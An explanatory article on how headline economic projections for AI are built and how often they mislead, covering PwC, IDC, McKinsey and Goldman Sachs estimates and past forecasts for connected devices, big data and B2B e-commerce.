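# How accurate are headline economic projections for new technologies, and how do they affect the AI race?

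## What do headline economic projections measure?

A headline projection is a single large figure for a technology's future economic worth, published for a wide audience. Consultancies, market-research firms, banks and international bodies all produce them. For example, the accounting and consulting network PwC estimated in *Sizing the prize* (June 2017) that artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. That would make gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) up to 14% higher.

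PwC's $15.7 trillion figure is the estimated difference in world GDP in 2030 between an economy with the AI that firms had yet to adopt in 2017 and one without it. It is not a forecast of AI companies' sales or of total economic growth since 2017. The technical report behind the figure, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), puts world GDP at about $75 trillion in 2016. On its baseline, the path the economy would have followed without the technology, GDP reaches about $114 trillion in 2030. AI adds up to $15.7 trillion, for a total of roughly $130 trillion at 2016 prices and market exchange rates.

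GDP statistics alone cannot show how much AI added to the economy, because nobody can observe what GDP would have been without it. Suppose that world GDP in 2030, adjusted for prices and exchange rates, is $120 trillion. AI may have added $6 trillion to the $114 trillion PwC expected without it. Or AI may have added the full $15.7 trillion after a pandemic and trade wars reduced that baseline to about $104 trillion. PwC more or less conceded this problem in 2017, when it warned that its results "may not show up directly into future economic growth figures".

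### One product, five numbers

Much of the confusion begins with the choice of what to count. Suppose a hypothetical sensor warns households a week before their boiler fails. It fits the boilers in ten million homes, and one million of those homes subscribe at $50 a year. Each subscriber also pays a local firm $20 a year to install and check the sensor. Subscribers would each have paid up to $150 a year in total, so each gets $80 a year of benefit beyond what they pay. Repair firms also gain, because a week's notice lets them plan their rounds. They spend the hours they save on other paid work, worth $40 a year for each home with a sensor.

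| Quantity | Sum | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor revenue | 1 million homes × $50 | $50 million |
| Spending | 1 million homes × $70 | $70 million |
| Total addressable market | 10 million homes × $50 | $500 million |
| GDP relative to the baseline | 1 million homes × $40 | $40 million |
| Economic potential, with consumer surplus, if half the homes adopt | 5 million homes × ($80 + $40) | $600 million |

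Every figure in the table is correct, and the largest is fifteen times the smallest. Vendor revenue is what the seller takes in, and spending also includes what buyers pay to everyone else. The total addressable market is the revenue available if every possible customer bought the product. The GDP figure is small because a household that spends $70 on the sensor spends $70 less on other things, so only the freed repair hours add to what the economy produces. The $80 is consumer surplus, the value users gain beyond what they pay, which GDP does not count. Economic potential is the value a technology could create at an assumed level of adoption, the share of possible users who use it at scale and not only in pilots. The figure here is based on adoption rising from a tenth to a half.

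Published figures for AI differ in these ways. PwC's technical report quotes a market forecast of almost $50 billion in vendor revenue from AI by 2020. PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (September 2026) projects what companies will spend on data centres and the chips inside them. Its figure is twice as large as PwC's 2017 one, but it is a cost, so it doesn't show that the expected gain from AI has doubled. It adds up some 25 years of annual spending, which rises from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2050.

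The period a projection covers causes as much confusion as the kind of quantity it measures. The market-research firm IDC (2025) projected that AI would have a cumulative impact of $22.3 trillion by 2030, "representing approximately 3.7%" of world GDP. A sum over several years cannot be a share of one year's output, so the 3.7% probably refers to the impact in 2030 alone. That was how IDC used the percentage a year earlier. According to Axios' *AI will add $19.9 trillion to global economy by 2030, IDC predicts* (2024), IDC then expected $19.9 trillion in total and $4.9 trillion in 2030, with the $4.9 trillion equal to 3.5% of world GDP.

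By November 2026, a survey of the world's internet by the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies had repeated the same two numbers without the word "cumulative". According to CCTV News' *2026年世界互联网大会蓝皮书发布* (2026), AI will contribute $22.3 trillion by 2030, or 3.7% of that year's world GDP. Taken literally, this implies a world economy of about $600 trillion, more than four times the $140 trillion that IDC's earlier figures imply for 2030. PwC's web page for *Sizing the prize* similarly blurs the period its own number covers, labelling the $15.7 trillion for a single year "Total economic impact of AI in the period to 2030".

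### Gross and net, level and growth

IDC's total is also close to a gross figure. It adds direct spending on AI, indirect spending such as building and powering data centres, and induced spending by people who earn more because of AI. IDC also counts efficiency gains as indirect effects. It estimates that every new dollar adopters spend on AI generates another $4.90 in the world economy. A net figure would subtract what the builders, electricity and money would have produced in other uses, and the income people lose when AI takes over their work. Axios pointed out that IDC's model leaves out the broader changes in jobs and wages.

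PwC came closer to a net figure in 2017 by modelling how displaced workers look for other jobs and prices adjust. But it also publishes figures that measure only transfers. Our Today's *AI adoption could reshape, boost global GDP* quotes its estimate that $7.1 trillion of revenue would shift between companies in 2025. Such a shift need not make the world richer, because some companies gain the revenue that others lose.

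Headline projections also differ in whether they report a level effect, which is how much larger output is in a given year, or a growth effect, which is how much faster output grows each year. Both kinds were released at the World Economic Forum's June 2017 meeting in Dalian, China. PwC reported a level effect, announcing that AI could make China's GDP 26% higher in 2030. Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Accelerate China’s Annual Growth Rate* (2017) projected a growth effect, with annual growth rising from 6.3% to 7.9% by 2035.

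PwC projects a higher level of output, while Accenture projects a faster rate of growth. To get from $75 trillion to $114 trillion between 2016 and 2030, the world economy must grow by about 3.0% a year; to get to $130 trillion, it must grow by about 4.0%. PwC's headline therefore amounts to one extra percentage point of growth a year for fourteen years, and PwC declined to claim that the long-run growth rate would change after that. If growth then returned to normal, the economy would stay about 14% larger than its baseline. A small increase in the growth rate, if it lasts long enough, eventually exceeds any such level effect. If China kept growing at 7.9% instead of Accenture's baseline of 6.3%, each further decade would leave its economy another 16% larger relative to the baseline.

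### The baseline that nobody observes

Both kinds of claim depend on the baseline. PwC built its baseline from population growth, growth in the capital stock, and technological change at its average historical pace. That historical pace already includes the effects of earlier major technologies, whose contributions fade as they mature. If AI only replaces those fading contributions and keeps growth at its usual rate, the baseline already includes AI's contribution, and adding it on top counts it twice.

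PwC wrote in 2017 that it was very difficult to tell whether AI's gains would add to the existing growth trend or were already part of it. Its technical report assumed that AI that firms had yet to install would have effects above the trend. Other consultancies' estimates, described in the same report, differed on this point. McKinsey had estimated that automation would add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points to annual growth over fifty years, without claiming that this came on top of normal productivity growth, while Accenture treated its estimated gains as additional. For its 2025 study, *Value in motion*, PwC adjusted standard GDP projections to exclude AI. This avoids counting AI's gains twice, at least in principle, but nobody will ever observe the adjusted path. Researchers can estimate what a tool did for one firm by comparing it with similar firms that lack the tool, but they have no second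 world economy without AI to use as a comparison.

### Forecast, scenario, potential

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario is a claim about what would happen if certain assumptions held. Someone can accept a scenario's arithmetic and still think its assumptions are unlikely. A statement of potential is also a scenario, usually one whose assumptions favour the technology.

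PwC's 2017 figure of $15.7 trillion came from a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, which represents how households, firms and governments buy from and sell to one another. PwC's *A multi-regional computable general equilibrium model of the UK economy* (2014), written for the British tax authority, states that "CGE models are scenario models". The modellers choose the speed of adoption. When PwC assumed that the world would reach the expected level of adoption in 2040 instead of 2030, the figure fell to $11.2 trillion. Two other variations gave $14.2 trillion and $15.2 trillion. PwC accurately described $11.2 trillion as the minimum across its scenarios, but the lowest of four runs of one model is a poor guide to how badly things could turn out. PwC's 2025 scenarios vary much more. By 2035, AI adds 1 percentage point to world GDP in the pessimistic case, 8 in a world with less trust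 and co-operation, and 15 in the best case, which is the figure Our Today used in its headline.

Some publishers explicitly present their projections as scenarios. *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK*, a British government report, gives baseline, optimistic and pessimistic scenarios because adoption is so hard to forecast. McKinsey's latest figure for the global value of applying AI to existing work is $2.52 trillion a year, falling to $1.67 trillion if deployment costs rise by 30%. According to IANS's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026), McKinsey called these numbers a modelled scenario, not a prediction.

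If forecasts come with probabilities, people can also check their calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes many such forecasts, about events that observers can recognise when they occur. "Up to $15.7 trillion" has no probability attached, and any result between nothing and $15.7 trillion is consistent with it.

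### How the caveats get lost

In McKinsey's *The Internet of Things*, Chui, Collins and Patel (2021) estimated that connected sensors and machines could enable between $5.5 trillion and $12.6 trillion of value in 2030. They explained in a sidebar that the estimates include consumer surplus and are neither contributions to GDP nor sales of devices. They also wrote that readers should not add the estimates together, because the applications overlap, and that the figures "are not adjusted for risk and probability".

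The most important caveat may be that McKinsey did not weight outcomes by their probability. In an expected value calculation, an application worth $1 trillion with a one-in-four chance of success counts for $250 billion. McKinsey estimated how many users would adopt each application, but did not discount for the chance that those estimates were too high.

Press coverage left out most of this. iTnews' *IoT industry's 2030 estimated value falls, still forecasted at $12.6 trillion* presented an estimate of the potential value to everyone who uses connected devices as a forecast of an industry's value. Middleton, writing for the site Transform Industry, gave the full range but also compared the $12.6 trillion with the GDP of the United States, a comparison that the sidebar rules out. Axios' *Internet of Things projected to generate up to $12.6 trillion by 2030* (2021) was more careful. It put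 the top figure in the headline, but then gave the range and warned that the full value was far from certain to be realised.

The firms that publish projections sometimes remove the caveats themselves, so journalists are not to blame for every omission. McKinsey's *What is the Internet of Things*, an explainer for general readers, keeps the top of the range but drops the bottom and the notes. PwC's *Sizing the prize* has a box headed "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction", and its summary says that GDP "could be up to 14% higher". A news release from PwC's Romanian office, *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* (2017), says that GDP "will be 14% higher" and omits the box. Chainey (2017), in *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* on the World Economic Forum's website, rounded the number up and left out the conditions. Ma (2017), in the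 China Daily article *AI will boost economy and create demand*, presented the number simply as what PwC "forecasts". A handful of articles cannot establish how often caveats are lost.

### Who publishes the figures, and for whom

The publishers mostly sell advice or data to the people who read the projections. PwC wrote *Sizing the prize* for business leaders deciding where to invest, told them that "Doing nothing is not a feasible option", and was using the findings in its work with clients. It later wrote that the report made a "compelling case for AI investment". McKinsey wrote its connected-device report for customers, suppliers, investors and policy makers. The report opens by describing the consulting practice behind it, which had served more than 350 large clients, but also states that nobody commissioned or sponsored the work. IDC sells market intelligence to technology professionals,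 executives and investors.

The commercial motive to publish large numbers is clear, but it can't fully explain why the projections are so large. In 2016 the consultancy Analysis Group published a study of AI's economic impact paid for by Facebook, which had a stake in the result. According to PwC, the study estimated an impact of $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, or at most $295 billion in an average year. PwC's own figure for 2030 alone is more than fifty times that.

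## How are the trillion-dollar figures for AI calculated?

Analysts can publish figures for the same technology that differ by a factor of fifty, partly because they use different methods. For a bottom-up estimate, they put a value on each of various uses of AI or tasks at work, then add the values together. For a top-down estimate, they start with a model of the whole economy, change some of its inputs to represent AI, and calculate how much GDP rises. The two methods can overlap, as in PwC's 2017 top-down model, which took many of its inputs from a list of nearly 300 uses of AI.

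### Adding up use cases

A use case is one specific application of a technology, such as drafting replies to customers' complaints. For each use case, analysts estimate the scale (how much companies spend on the activity), the impact (how much of that spending AI saves where companies use it) and the adoption (how much of the spending belongs to companies that use it). Then they multiply:

value = scale × impact × adoption

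Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on some activity. If AI saves 10% wherever it is used and adoption is 40%, the value is $40 billion a year. With a 7% saving and 20% adoption, it is $14 billion. An analyst could defend either set of inputs, but the second estimate is almost two thirds lower. Because the inputs are multiplied, errors in the same direction compound. If scale, impact and adoption are each 30% too high, the total is about 120% too high.

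Adding up dozens of use cases cancels out some errors, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. But it doesn't correct an optimistic assumption that all the estimates share, for instance about adoption.

McKinsey used this method for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Chui and Yee (2023), in *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*, put its potential at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across 63 use cases. McKinsey's underlying report, *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), expressed many of the gains as a share of what companies already spend, such as 30% to 45% of customer service costs.

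The most important assumption here is the adoption rate. McKinsey calculated what the use cases would be worth if companies applied them across industries, so adoption is in effect 100%. At 40% adoption, the same savings come to between $1.0 trillion and $1.8 trillion. McKinsey did consider the speed of adoption in a separate part of the report, where it estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through 2040. Where the result falls in that range depends on how fast firms adopt the technology and what workers do with the time it frees, uncertainties that the $4.4 trillion figure leaves out.

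McKinsey had limited evidence for the size of the savings. It cited a study of a company with 5,000 customer-service agents, where an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14%. That reduces the labour needed per issue by about 12%, well short of McKinsey's 30% to 45%. The assistant only suggested replies for people to send, and newer systems can handle many enquiries on their own, so the larger savings may be possible. But in 2023 McKinsey's range was a judgement about what companies would manage to do with the technology.

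Expressing the total as profits can also mislead. A company that cuts its costs may keep the savings, but if all its competitors cut theirs too, they will probably lower their prices, and much of the gain will go to customers. Chui and Yee wrote of value "equivalent to" trillions in profits, which is not a prediction that profits will rise by that amount.

### Starting from tasks

In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, used a different bottom-up method in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They started with databases that break occupations down into tasks, and judged which kinds of task generative AI could do. They assumed that it could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. On this basis, they estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of the work in the United States and 18%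 of the work worldwide.

Automating a task adds to output only if people do something useful with the time saved. Briggs and Kodnani assumed that most workers would keep their jobs and spend at least some of the freed hours on other productive work, and that those who lost their jobs would eventually find new ones. On these assumptions, they estimated that AI could raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. They also estimated that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points to annual US productivity growth for a decade. That decade begins only once adoption is widespread, so the US estimate isn't tied to specific years.

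The result depends heavily on how difficult a task AI can do. When Briggs and Kodnani varied AI's abilities and the pace and extent of automation, the estimated effect on annual US growth ranged from 0.3 to about 3 percentage points. They based the limit on task difficulty on their own judgement and their reading of the literature on generative AI's probable uses. They had better evidence that displaced workers find new jobs, because about 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But that shift took place over about eighty years, so it is weak evidence of how quickly people would find new work within ten.

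Even if AI can do a task, a company will not automate it when the AI costs more than the employee. Economists who ask which tasks are worth automating have reached much smaller totals.

### Subtracting what AI costs

McKinsey added cost to the calculation in *The AI Value Curve* (October 2026). According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026), the model covers 831 occupations, broken down by region and industry. For selected tasks in each, McKinsey compared the cost of labour, including benefits and overheads, with the cost of using AI and having people check and correct its work. Tasks where AI is cheaper add up to $2.52 trillion a year. Financial services contribute $530 billion of this, education $410 billion, technology, media and telecommunications $360 billion, and health care $310 billion.

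The 30% rise in costs cuts the total value by 34%, to $1.67 trillion. IANS reports a similar fall for the United States, from $960 billion to $640 billion. The drop is so large because the value is the difference between two bigger numbers, the cost of human labour and the cost of AI. If a task costs $100 with human labour and $60 with AI, AI saves $40. If the AI becomes 30% more expensive, it costs $78, and the saving shrinks to $22. If the AI had cost $80 to begin with, it would now cost $104, and the company would go back to using people.

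The published totals also allow a rough estimate of those two bigger numbers. If McKinsey's model subtracts AI costs from labour costs and drops tasks where AI would cost more than the labour it replaces, a 30% rise in AI costs can remove $850 billion only if those costs start at $2.8 trillion a year or more. The labour replaced must then cost at least $5.4 trillion a year. By the same reasoning, a 30% fall in AI costs would add at least $850 billion.

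This estimate depends heavily on the cost of AI, and it isn't clear whether that cost will rise or fall. McKinsey said several things could raise it, including shortages of specialised chips, limited power for data centres and trade restrictions on hardware. It has also written that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, is falling while companies' total spending on AI keeps rising. Tokens can get cheaper without making a task cheaper, because a more capable system may use many more of them to do it.

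The $2.52 trillion is just below the bottom of McKinsey's 2023 range, but the two figures cover different things, so the lower one isn't a downgrade. The 2023 range is the potential value of 63 uses of generative AI at full adoption, including benefits such as more effective marketing as well as saved labour. The 2026 figure is the value of using AI for selected tasks within existing jobs, minus the costs of running and checking it. Both figures could be right even if generative AI has become far more valuable since 2023.

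The 2026 figure is still not net of all costs. As EconoTimes explains, McKinsey left out what companies spend on infrastructure, software platforms, training and reorganisation before they can use AI this way. McKinsey also did not estimate how companies, workers and customers would share the gains.

### Modelling the whole economy

Bottom-up totals leave out how the economy adjusts to AI. If AI makes accountancy cheaper, businesses spend less on accountants and more on other things, some accountants change jobs, and prices and wages shift throughout the economy. A general equilibrium model like PwC's includes these adjustments because it solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once.

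PwC's 2017 model divides the world into seven regions, each with seven sectors. It starts from 2011 data on what each sector buys from the others. The model can only calculate the effects of the changes PwC entered, which it did through two channels, productivity and consumption.

To project productivity gains, PwC needed to estimate how much more a worker produces when a company adopts AI. Almost no data on this existed in 2017, so PwC used the stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery between 1997 and 2015 as a stand-in for AI. It estimated that a 1% increase in this stock per worker was associated with a productivity increase of 0.21% in Britain, 0.51% in the United States and 0.94% in China. PwC then multiplied estimates like these by the amount of AI it expected companies in each sector to install.

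To work out that amount, PwC assumed that companies would automate every job with more than a 70% chance of automation by 2030 and spend part of the saved wages on more AI. It also added a long-run trend in spending on AI that helps workers without replacing them.

The productivity channel therefore depends on AI having the same effect as earlier computers and machines. PwC stated this assumption but had no way to test it. It also changed negative estimates for some sectors to zero, which could only raise the total. Its reason was that automation could not make a sector less productive. That may be true, but random error also makes some estimates too high, and PwC did not correct those.

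China accounts for about $3.6 trillion of the $6.6 trillion that PwC projects the world will gain through productivity, and the Chinese inputs are among the weakest. PwC had no data on how many Chinese jobs AI could automate, so it used South Korea's. Its equation for China also failed a standard test of whether it had the right form. PwC did not think this mattered much, because it regarded its equations as approximations.

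The consumption channel starts with the list of uses. PwC and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, scored each use from 1 to 5 on how much AI could personalise a product, improve its quality or save its user time. PwC then had to turn these scores into percentages, and the evidence for doing so was thin:

- For personalisation, it relied on a consumer survey by Deloitte, a rival firm, about products such as clothing, holidays and soft drinks. On average people would pay 25% more for a personalised version. But the sector with the highest score for personalisation was health, education and other services, which are rather different from soft drinks.
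- For quality, PwC found little to go on, so it asked its own economists for the smallest effect that seemed reasonable for each score.
- For time, it used data from a sleep-tracking app to work out how many waking hours people have. The effect on GDP turned out to be negligible.

In PwC's model, better products raise GDP by $9.1 trillion, even though GDP does not count consumer surplus. According to PwC, most of this gain comes indirectly, through new firms. Better products make people want to buy more, which raises profits and attracts new firms. The new firms compete, prices fall, and households can afford to buy more of everything. Without these firms, PwC finds, the direct appeal of better products adds little to GDP.

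More than half of the headline figure thus depends on how easily new firms can enter a market. PwC assumed that entry would remain as easy as it was in 2017. It warned that entry might become harder if a few companies kept control of the data, but did not calculate how much this would reduce the gain.

### What PwC tested, and what it didn't

The pace of adoption affected the result more than any other assumption PwC varied. The ten-year delay behind the $11.2 trillion figure cut the result by 29%, while making AI's effect on product quality 35% smaller cut it by only about 3%. PwC cited a large literature showing that new technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This supports the shape of PwC's adoption curve but not its dates, which PwC based on the judgement of its specialists and on an index of national innovation that it used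 to slow adoption in less innovative regions.

PwC did not vary the productivity estimates in these tests because it considered them robust. This is hard to justify, since the productivity channel scales roughly in proportion to them. If China's response to AI had been as weak as PwC found Britain's to be, the boost to Chinese productivity would have been less than a quarter as large.

Other choices made the figure too low. PwC assumed no AI adoption in India, Africa or Oceania, so in its model these regions gain only through trade. It also left out any technology that nobody had conceived of by 2017. Companies and journalists still quote the $15.7 trillion when discussing chatbots and AI agents, but PwC calculated it more than five years before ChatGPT was released. If AI does add that much by 2030, part of the gain will come from sources that the model left out.

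### Why 45% and 58% are both right

PwC's summary of *Sizing the prize* attributes 45% of the gains by 2030 to product enhancements. But the $15.7 trillion total consists of $6.6 trillion from productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumption, so consumption's share is 58%. The two percentages cover different periods. PwC's technical report gives 58% as consumption's share in 2030 alone, and says that productivity supplies about 55% of the gains from 2017 to 2030, which leaves about 45% for consumption. International Finance correctly reported that productivity accounts for over half of all gains across the period.

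The shares differ because the productivity gains arrive sooner. In PwC's main scenario, they level off after about 2025, while the consumption gains come only after new firms enter and prices fall. For example, if productivity added 3, 5 and 6 units in three successive years and consumption added 1, 3 and 8, consumption would supply 57% of the gain in the last year but only 46% of the three-year total.

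### PwC's 2025 scenarios

*Value in motion* replaced PwC's single main result with three scenarios for 2035, each combining assumptions about AI, climate policy and politics. PwC calls the 15-point scenario Trust-Based Transformation, the 8-point one Tense Transition and the 1-point one Turbulent Times. Trade Magazin's *PwC Value in Motion* describes the best case as an extra percentage point of growth a year, comparable to the 19th-century industrial revolution.

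The 15 points and the 14% from 2017 may be in different units, so the newer figure may not be an increase. PwC's *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* suggests that the 15 points are added to total growth over the period. If the economy would have grown by 30% without AI and grows by 45% with it, growth is 15 points higher, but output is only about 12% higher.

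The baseline has changed as well. PwC took a standard projection from climate research and cut its growth rate by a fifth to exclude AI. Suppose the standard projection is for growth of 3% a year from 2023 to 2035, or 43% in total. PwC's adjustment reduces this to 2.4% a year, or 33% in total. AI must then add 10 points just to return the economy to the standard projection, so only 5 of the 15 points in the best case would be growth beyond it. In the middle scenario, where AI adds 8 points, the economy would grow slightly less than in the standard projection.

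PwC based the cut of a fifth on a 2011 McKinsey publication by James Manyika and Charles Roxburgh on the internet's contribution to growth. PwC acknowledged that nobody had defined how much of the standard projection comes from AI. It also reduced the baseline by a further 6.8% of GDP for climate damage, using a paper by Kotz and colleagues (2024) that *Nature* later retracted. PwC noted the retraction in December 2025 and said that any revision would leave the relative size of the three scenarios unchanged. It is reasonable to compare the scenarios on that basis, but a revision could still change the projected size of the economy.

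PwC also changed how it estimates the spread of AI. The 2025 study simulates companies that are responsible, typical or reckless in their use of AI, and tracks how investment, accidents, regulation and public trust affect one another. PwC's specialists set the strength of these links by "T-shirt sizing", from extra small to extra large. Each size is twice as strong as the one below, so choosing one size too large doubles the effect.

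Much of the difference between the best and worst scenarios comes from the mix of companies. In the best case, about two thirds of companies use AI responsibly. In the worst, about two thirds do no more than the law requires. PwC took these proportions from discussions with its own specialists in AI strategy and responsible AI, services it sells. The simulation assumes that accidents and distrust would slow adoption, so the gap between 15 points and 1 is not evidence that they would, though they may well do so.

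## How did projections for connected devices, big data and online trade turn out?

PwC's best-known AI figure is for 2030 and its newer scenarios are for 2035, so nobody can check them yet. But consultancies and research firms made similar claims about earlier technologies, and the target dates for some of those have passed. In three cases, somebody later produced numbers to compare with the original claims: McKinsey's estimates for connected devices, its estimates for big data, and Forrester and Gartner's dot-com-era forecasts of online trade between companies.

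### Connected devices

The McKinsey Global Institute's 2015 study *Mapping the value beyond the hype* estimated that connected sensors and machines could be worth $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion in 2020 and $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion in 2025. These figures describe economic potential, but they include an estimate of adoption in each year, so they are close enough to forecasts to check against actual results.

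McKinsey later revised its own projections. In 2021 Chui and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer data and estimated $0.74 trillion to $1.6 trillion for 2020, about a third lower than before at the bottom of the range and more than half lower at the top. They projected $2.8 trillion to $6.3 trillion for 2025, down 28% at the bottom and 44% at the top.

McKinsey's summary sounds more favourable. It puts the value captured by the end of 2020 at $1.6 trillion, in the lower end of the 2015 range, but this is the top of the revised range. The bottom of the revised range, $0.74 trillion, is a third below the bottom of the 2015 range. Elsewhere, the same report puts the value generated in 2020 at $1.3 trillion, which would only just fall inside the 2015 range. So the original estimate was either slightly too high or far too high, and which of these is true can't be determined from McKinsey's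 review.

The breakdown by setting is more informative than the total. The table compares the two estimates for 2020, in billions of dollars. "Outside" covers the spaces between cities, such as railway lines and shipping routes, and "factories" includes farms and hospitals.

| Setting | Estimated in 2015 | Estimated in 2021 | New range compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 350–1,075 | 140–360 | Almost entirely below |
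| Human health | 60–540 | 120–280 | Inside |
| Work sites | 100–180 | 40–130 | Partly below |
| Cities | 120–730 | 160–290 | Inside |
| Retail | 90–250 | 50–110 | Mostly below |
| Outside | 160–240 | 50–100 | Entirely below |
| Homes | 60–100 | 90–160 | Mostly above |
| Vehicles | 130–460 | 70–120 | Entirely below |
| Offices | 20–50 | 10–40 | Partly below |

The new estimates fell wholly within McKinsey's 2015 ranges only for health and cities, which had the two widest ranges. The top figure was nine times the bottom one for health and six times for cities. The range for "outside" was the narrowest, and the new estimate did not overlap with it. McKinsey did not attach probabilities to its ranges, so this isn't a formal test of calibration, but it suggests that most of them were too narrow as well as too high.

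Chui and colleagues attributed 75% of the drop in the top estimate for 2025 to slower adoption and the other 25% to smaller benefits from each use. These shares exclude outside influences such as oil prices and economic growth, which made little difference. Factories were the largest item in the 2015 estimate, and the cut to their top estimate equals about 40% of the total cut. About 70% of manufacturers had been unable to get beyond pilot projects.

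According to Chui and colleagues, the technology was generally good enough, except in vehicles, where autonomous driving was technically and legally harder than McKinsey had expected. Companies struggled most with changing how their staff worked, but also with the technology's cost, security, and devices from different makers that could not exchange data.

Connected devices in homes did better than McKinsey had predicted. The share of households in developed countries with devices that automate chores, such as robot vacuum cleaners, rose from 3% to 10%, and interest in voice assistants grew. Homes were the only setting where the estimates for both 2020 and 2025 went up. But they were a small part of the total, and the top estimate for all settings in 2025 fell by $4.8 trillion even though the one for homes rose by $170 billion.

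All of this compares one set of estimates with another. Chui and colleagues reused the 2015 method and took their figures for adoption and benefit from the collective judgement of specialists, even for 2020, which was over when they published. If the method counts benefits that nobody received, or counts the same benefit twice where uses overlap, both sets of estimates contain the error and the comparison can't reveal it. However, they published a large downward revision of their own firm's number despite their commercial interest in a large figure, which few publishers of headline projections have done.

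The revised figures for 2025 have now come due as well, and they were still demanding, since the top scenario required value to almost quadruple between 2020 and 2025. At the end of 2025, Consultancy.uk's *Five predictions for 2025, revisited* (2025) could not establish whether they had been met, because McKinsey had not updated its estimate and there was no officially accepted measure of what connected devices add to the world economy. Several reports from 2025 nevertheless cited the original range of $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion as current, four years after McKinsey had withdrawn it. Consultancy.uk itself gave the $1.6 trillion as McKinsey's finding and left out the lower end of the range. It suggested that anyone excited by McKinsey's $4.4 trillion estimate for generative AI should look at this episode first.

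### Big data

McKinsey's *Big data* (2011) estimated what several sectors could gain by collecting and analysing much larger quantities of data. Five years later, in *The Age of Analytics* (2016), McKinsey estimated how much of that potential each had captured:

| Sector | Share of the 2011 potential captured by 2016 |
|---|---|
| Location-based services | 50–60% |
| US retail | 30–40% |
| Manufacturing | 20–30% |
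| EU public sector | 10–20% |
| US health care | 10–20% |

2016 was too early to conclude that the projections had failed in four of the five sectors. For location data, the 2011 report looked about ten years ahead, so 2016 was about halfway. On the usual S-shaped curve of adoption, capturing half of the potential by then is on schedule or better. If the same horizon applies to the other sectors, US retail was somewhat behind, while health care and the European public sector were far behind and would have had to capture 80% to 90% of the potential in the remaining five years.

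Even falling short of that would not strictly have refuted the 2011 figures, because they were estimates of potential. A low share captured might mean that hospitals were slow or that McKinsey had overestimated the potential, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. But a reader who took the 2011 figures as a guide to the next five years would have been wrong by a factor of two in the best sector and five to ten in the worst.

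McKinsey was again assessing its own work. The order of the sectors is probably more reliable than the percentages, because a bias in the method would change the order only if it affected some sectors more than others.

### Online trade between companies

The forecasts of business-to-business (B2B) electronic commerce are easier to check because they concern sales, which a statistical agency can count. In *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*, published in 2000, the research firm Forrester predicted that American companies would sell each other $2.7 trillion of goods online in 2004. It expected 53% of this, about $1.4 trillion, to pass through electronic marketplaces, websites where many buyers and sellers could find one another through auctions and exchanges. Forrester built the forecast from interviews, government and industry data, and a model of 13 supply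 chains for physical goods. For the report it interviewed 80 executives at large companies, and more than 90% of the firms described plans to buy and sell on the internet.

The Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004* reports that American manufacturers and wholesalers made $1.82 trillion of electronic sales that year, about two thirds of what Forrester had predicted. That looks respectable for a forecast made four years earlier, before a stock market crash and a recession.

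But most of the $1.82 trillion was probably not the kind of trade Forrester was forecasting. The Census Bureau counted every sale made over a computer network, including sales by electronic data interchange (EDI), a standard format that lets one company's computer send orders and invoices directly to another's. Companies had used EDI over private networks for years before they began to trade on the web. In 2004, EDI accounted for 85% of electronic sales by merchant wholesalers, excluding manufacturers' sales branches. Forrester defined B2B e-commerce as trade "in which the final order is placed over the Internet", which excludes orders placed over private networks.

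The size of Forrester's error therefore depends on how much EDI is excluded. The Census Bureau did not publish the EDI share for manufacturers, and some EDI ran over the internet and so meets Forrester's definition. The table assumes that manufacturers and their sales branches used EDI as heavily as other wholesalers did.

| What counts as online trade | US total in 2004 | Forecast as a multiple of the total |
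|---|---|---|
| All electronic sales | $1.82 trillion | 1.5 |
| Sales without EDI, plus half of EDI sales | $1.05 trillion | 2.6 |
| Sales without EDI | $0.27 trillion | 9.9 |

Forrester's forecast looks most accurate against the first row and least accurate against the last. The correct figure under Forrester's definition is somewhere between them, but the Census figures don't include two numbers needed to calculate it. If manufacturers used EDI for only half of their electronic sales, for example, the last row would rise to about $0.62 trillion, and the forecast would be a little over four times too high.

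The official count also left out farming, mining, utilities, construction, about a third of services, and wholesale agents, brokers and electronic markets. The sectors it covered accounted for about 74% of the economic activity in the 2002 Economic Census. If the missing sectors had made about 11% of their sales electronically, the average for the covered sectors, they would have added roughly $0.7 trillion and nearly closed the gap in the first row. That assumption is too generous to Forrester, because the services that the Census Bureau did cover made only about 1% of their sales electronically, and Forrester was modelling goods. The bureau's figures also include goods that manufacturers shipped to their own plants, which isn't trade between companies.

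### The marketplaces that did not take over

Forrester was more clearly wrong about how companies would trade. It expected growth in direct links between pairs of companies to taper off after 2001, as firms moved to marketplaces where they could switch partners at no cost. But according to the Census Bureau's evidence from wholesalers, EDI, a direct link between companies that already know each other, still accounted for most of the growth in B2B e-commerce in 2004.

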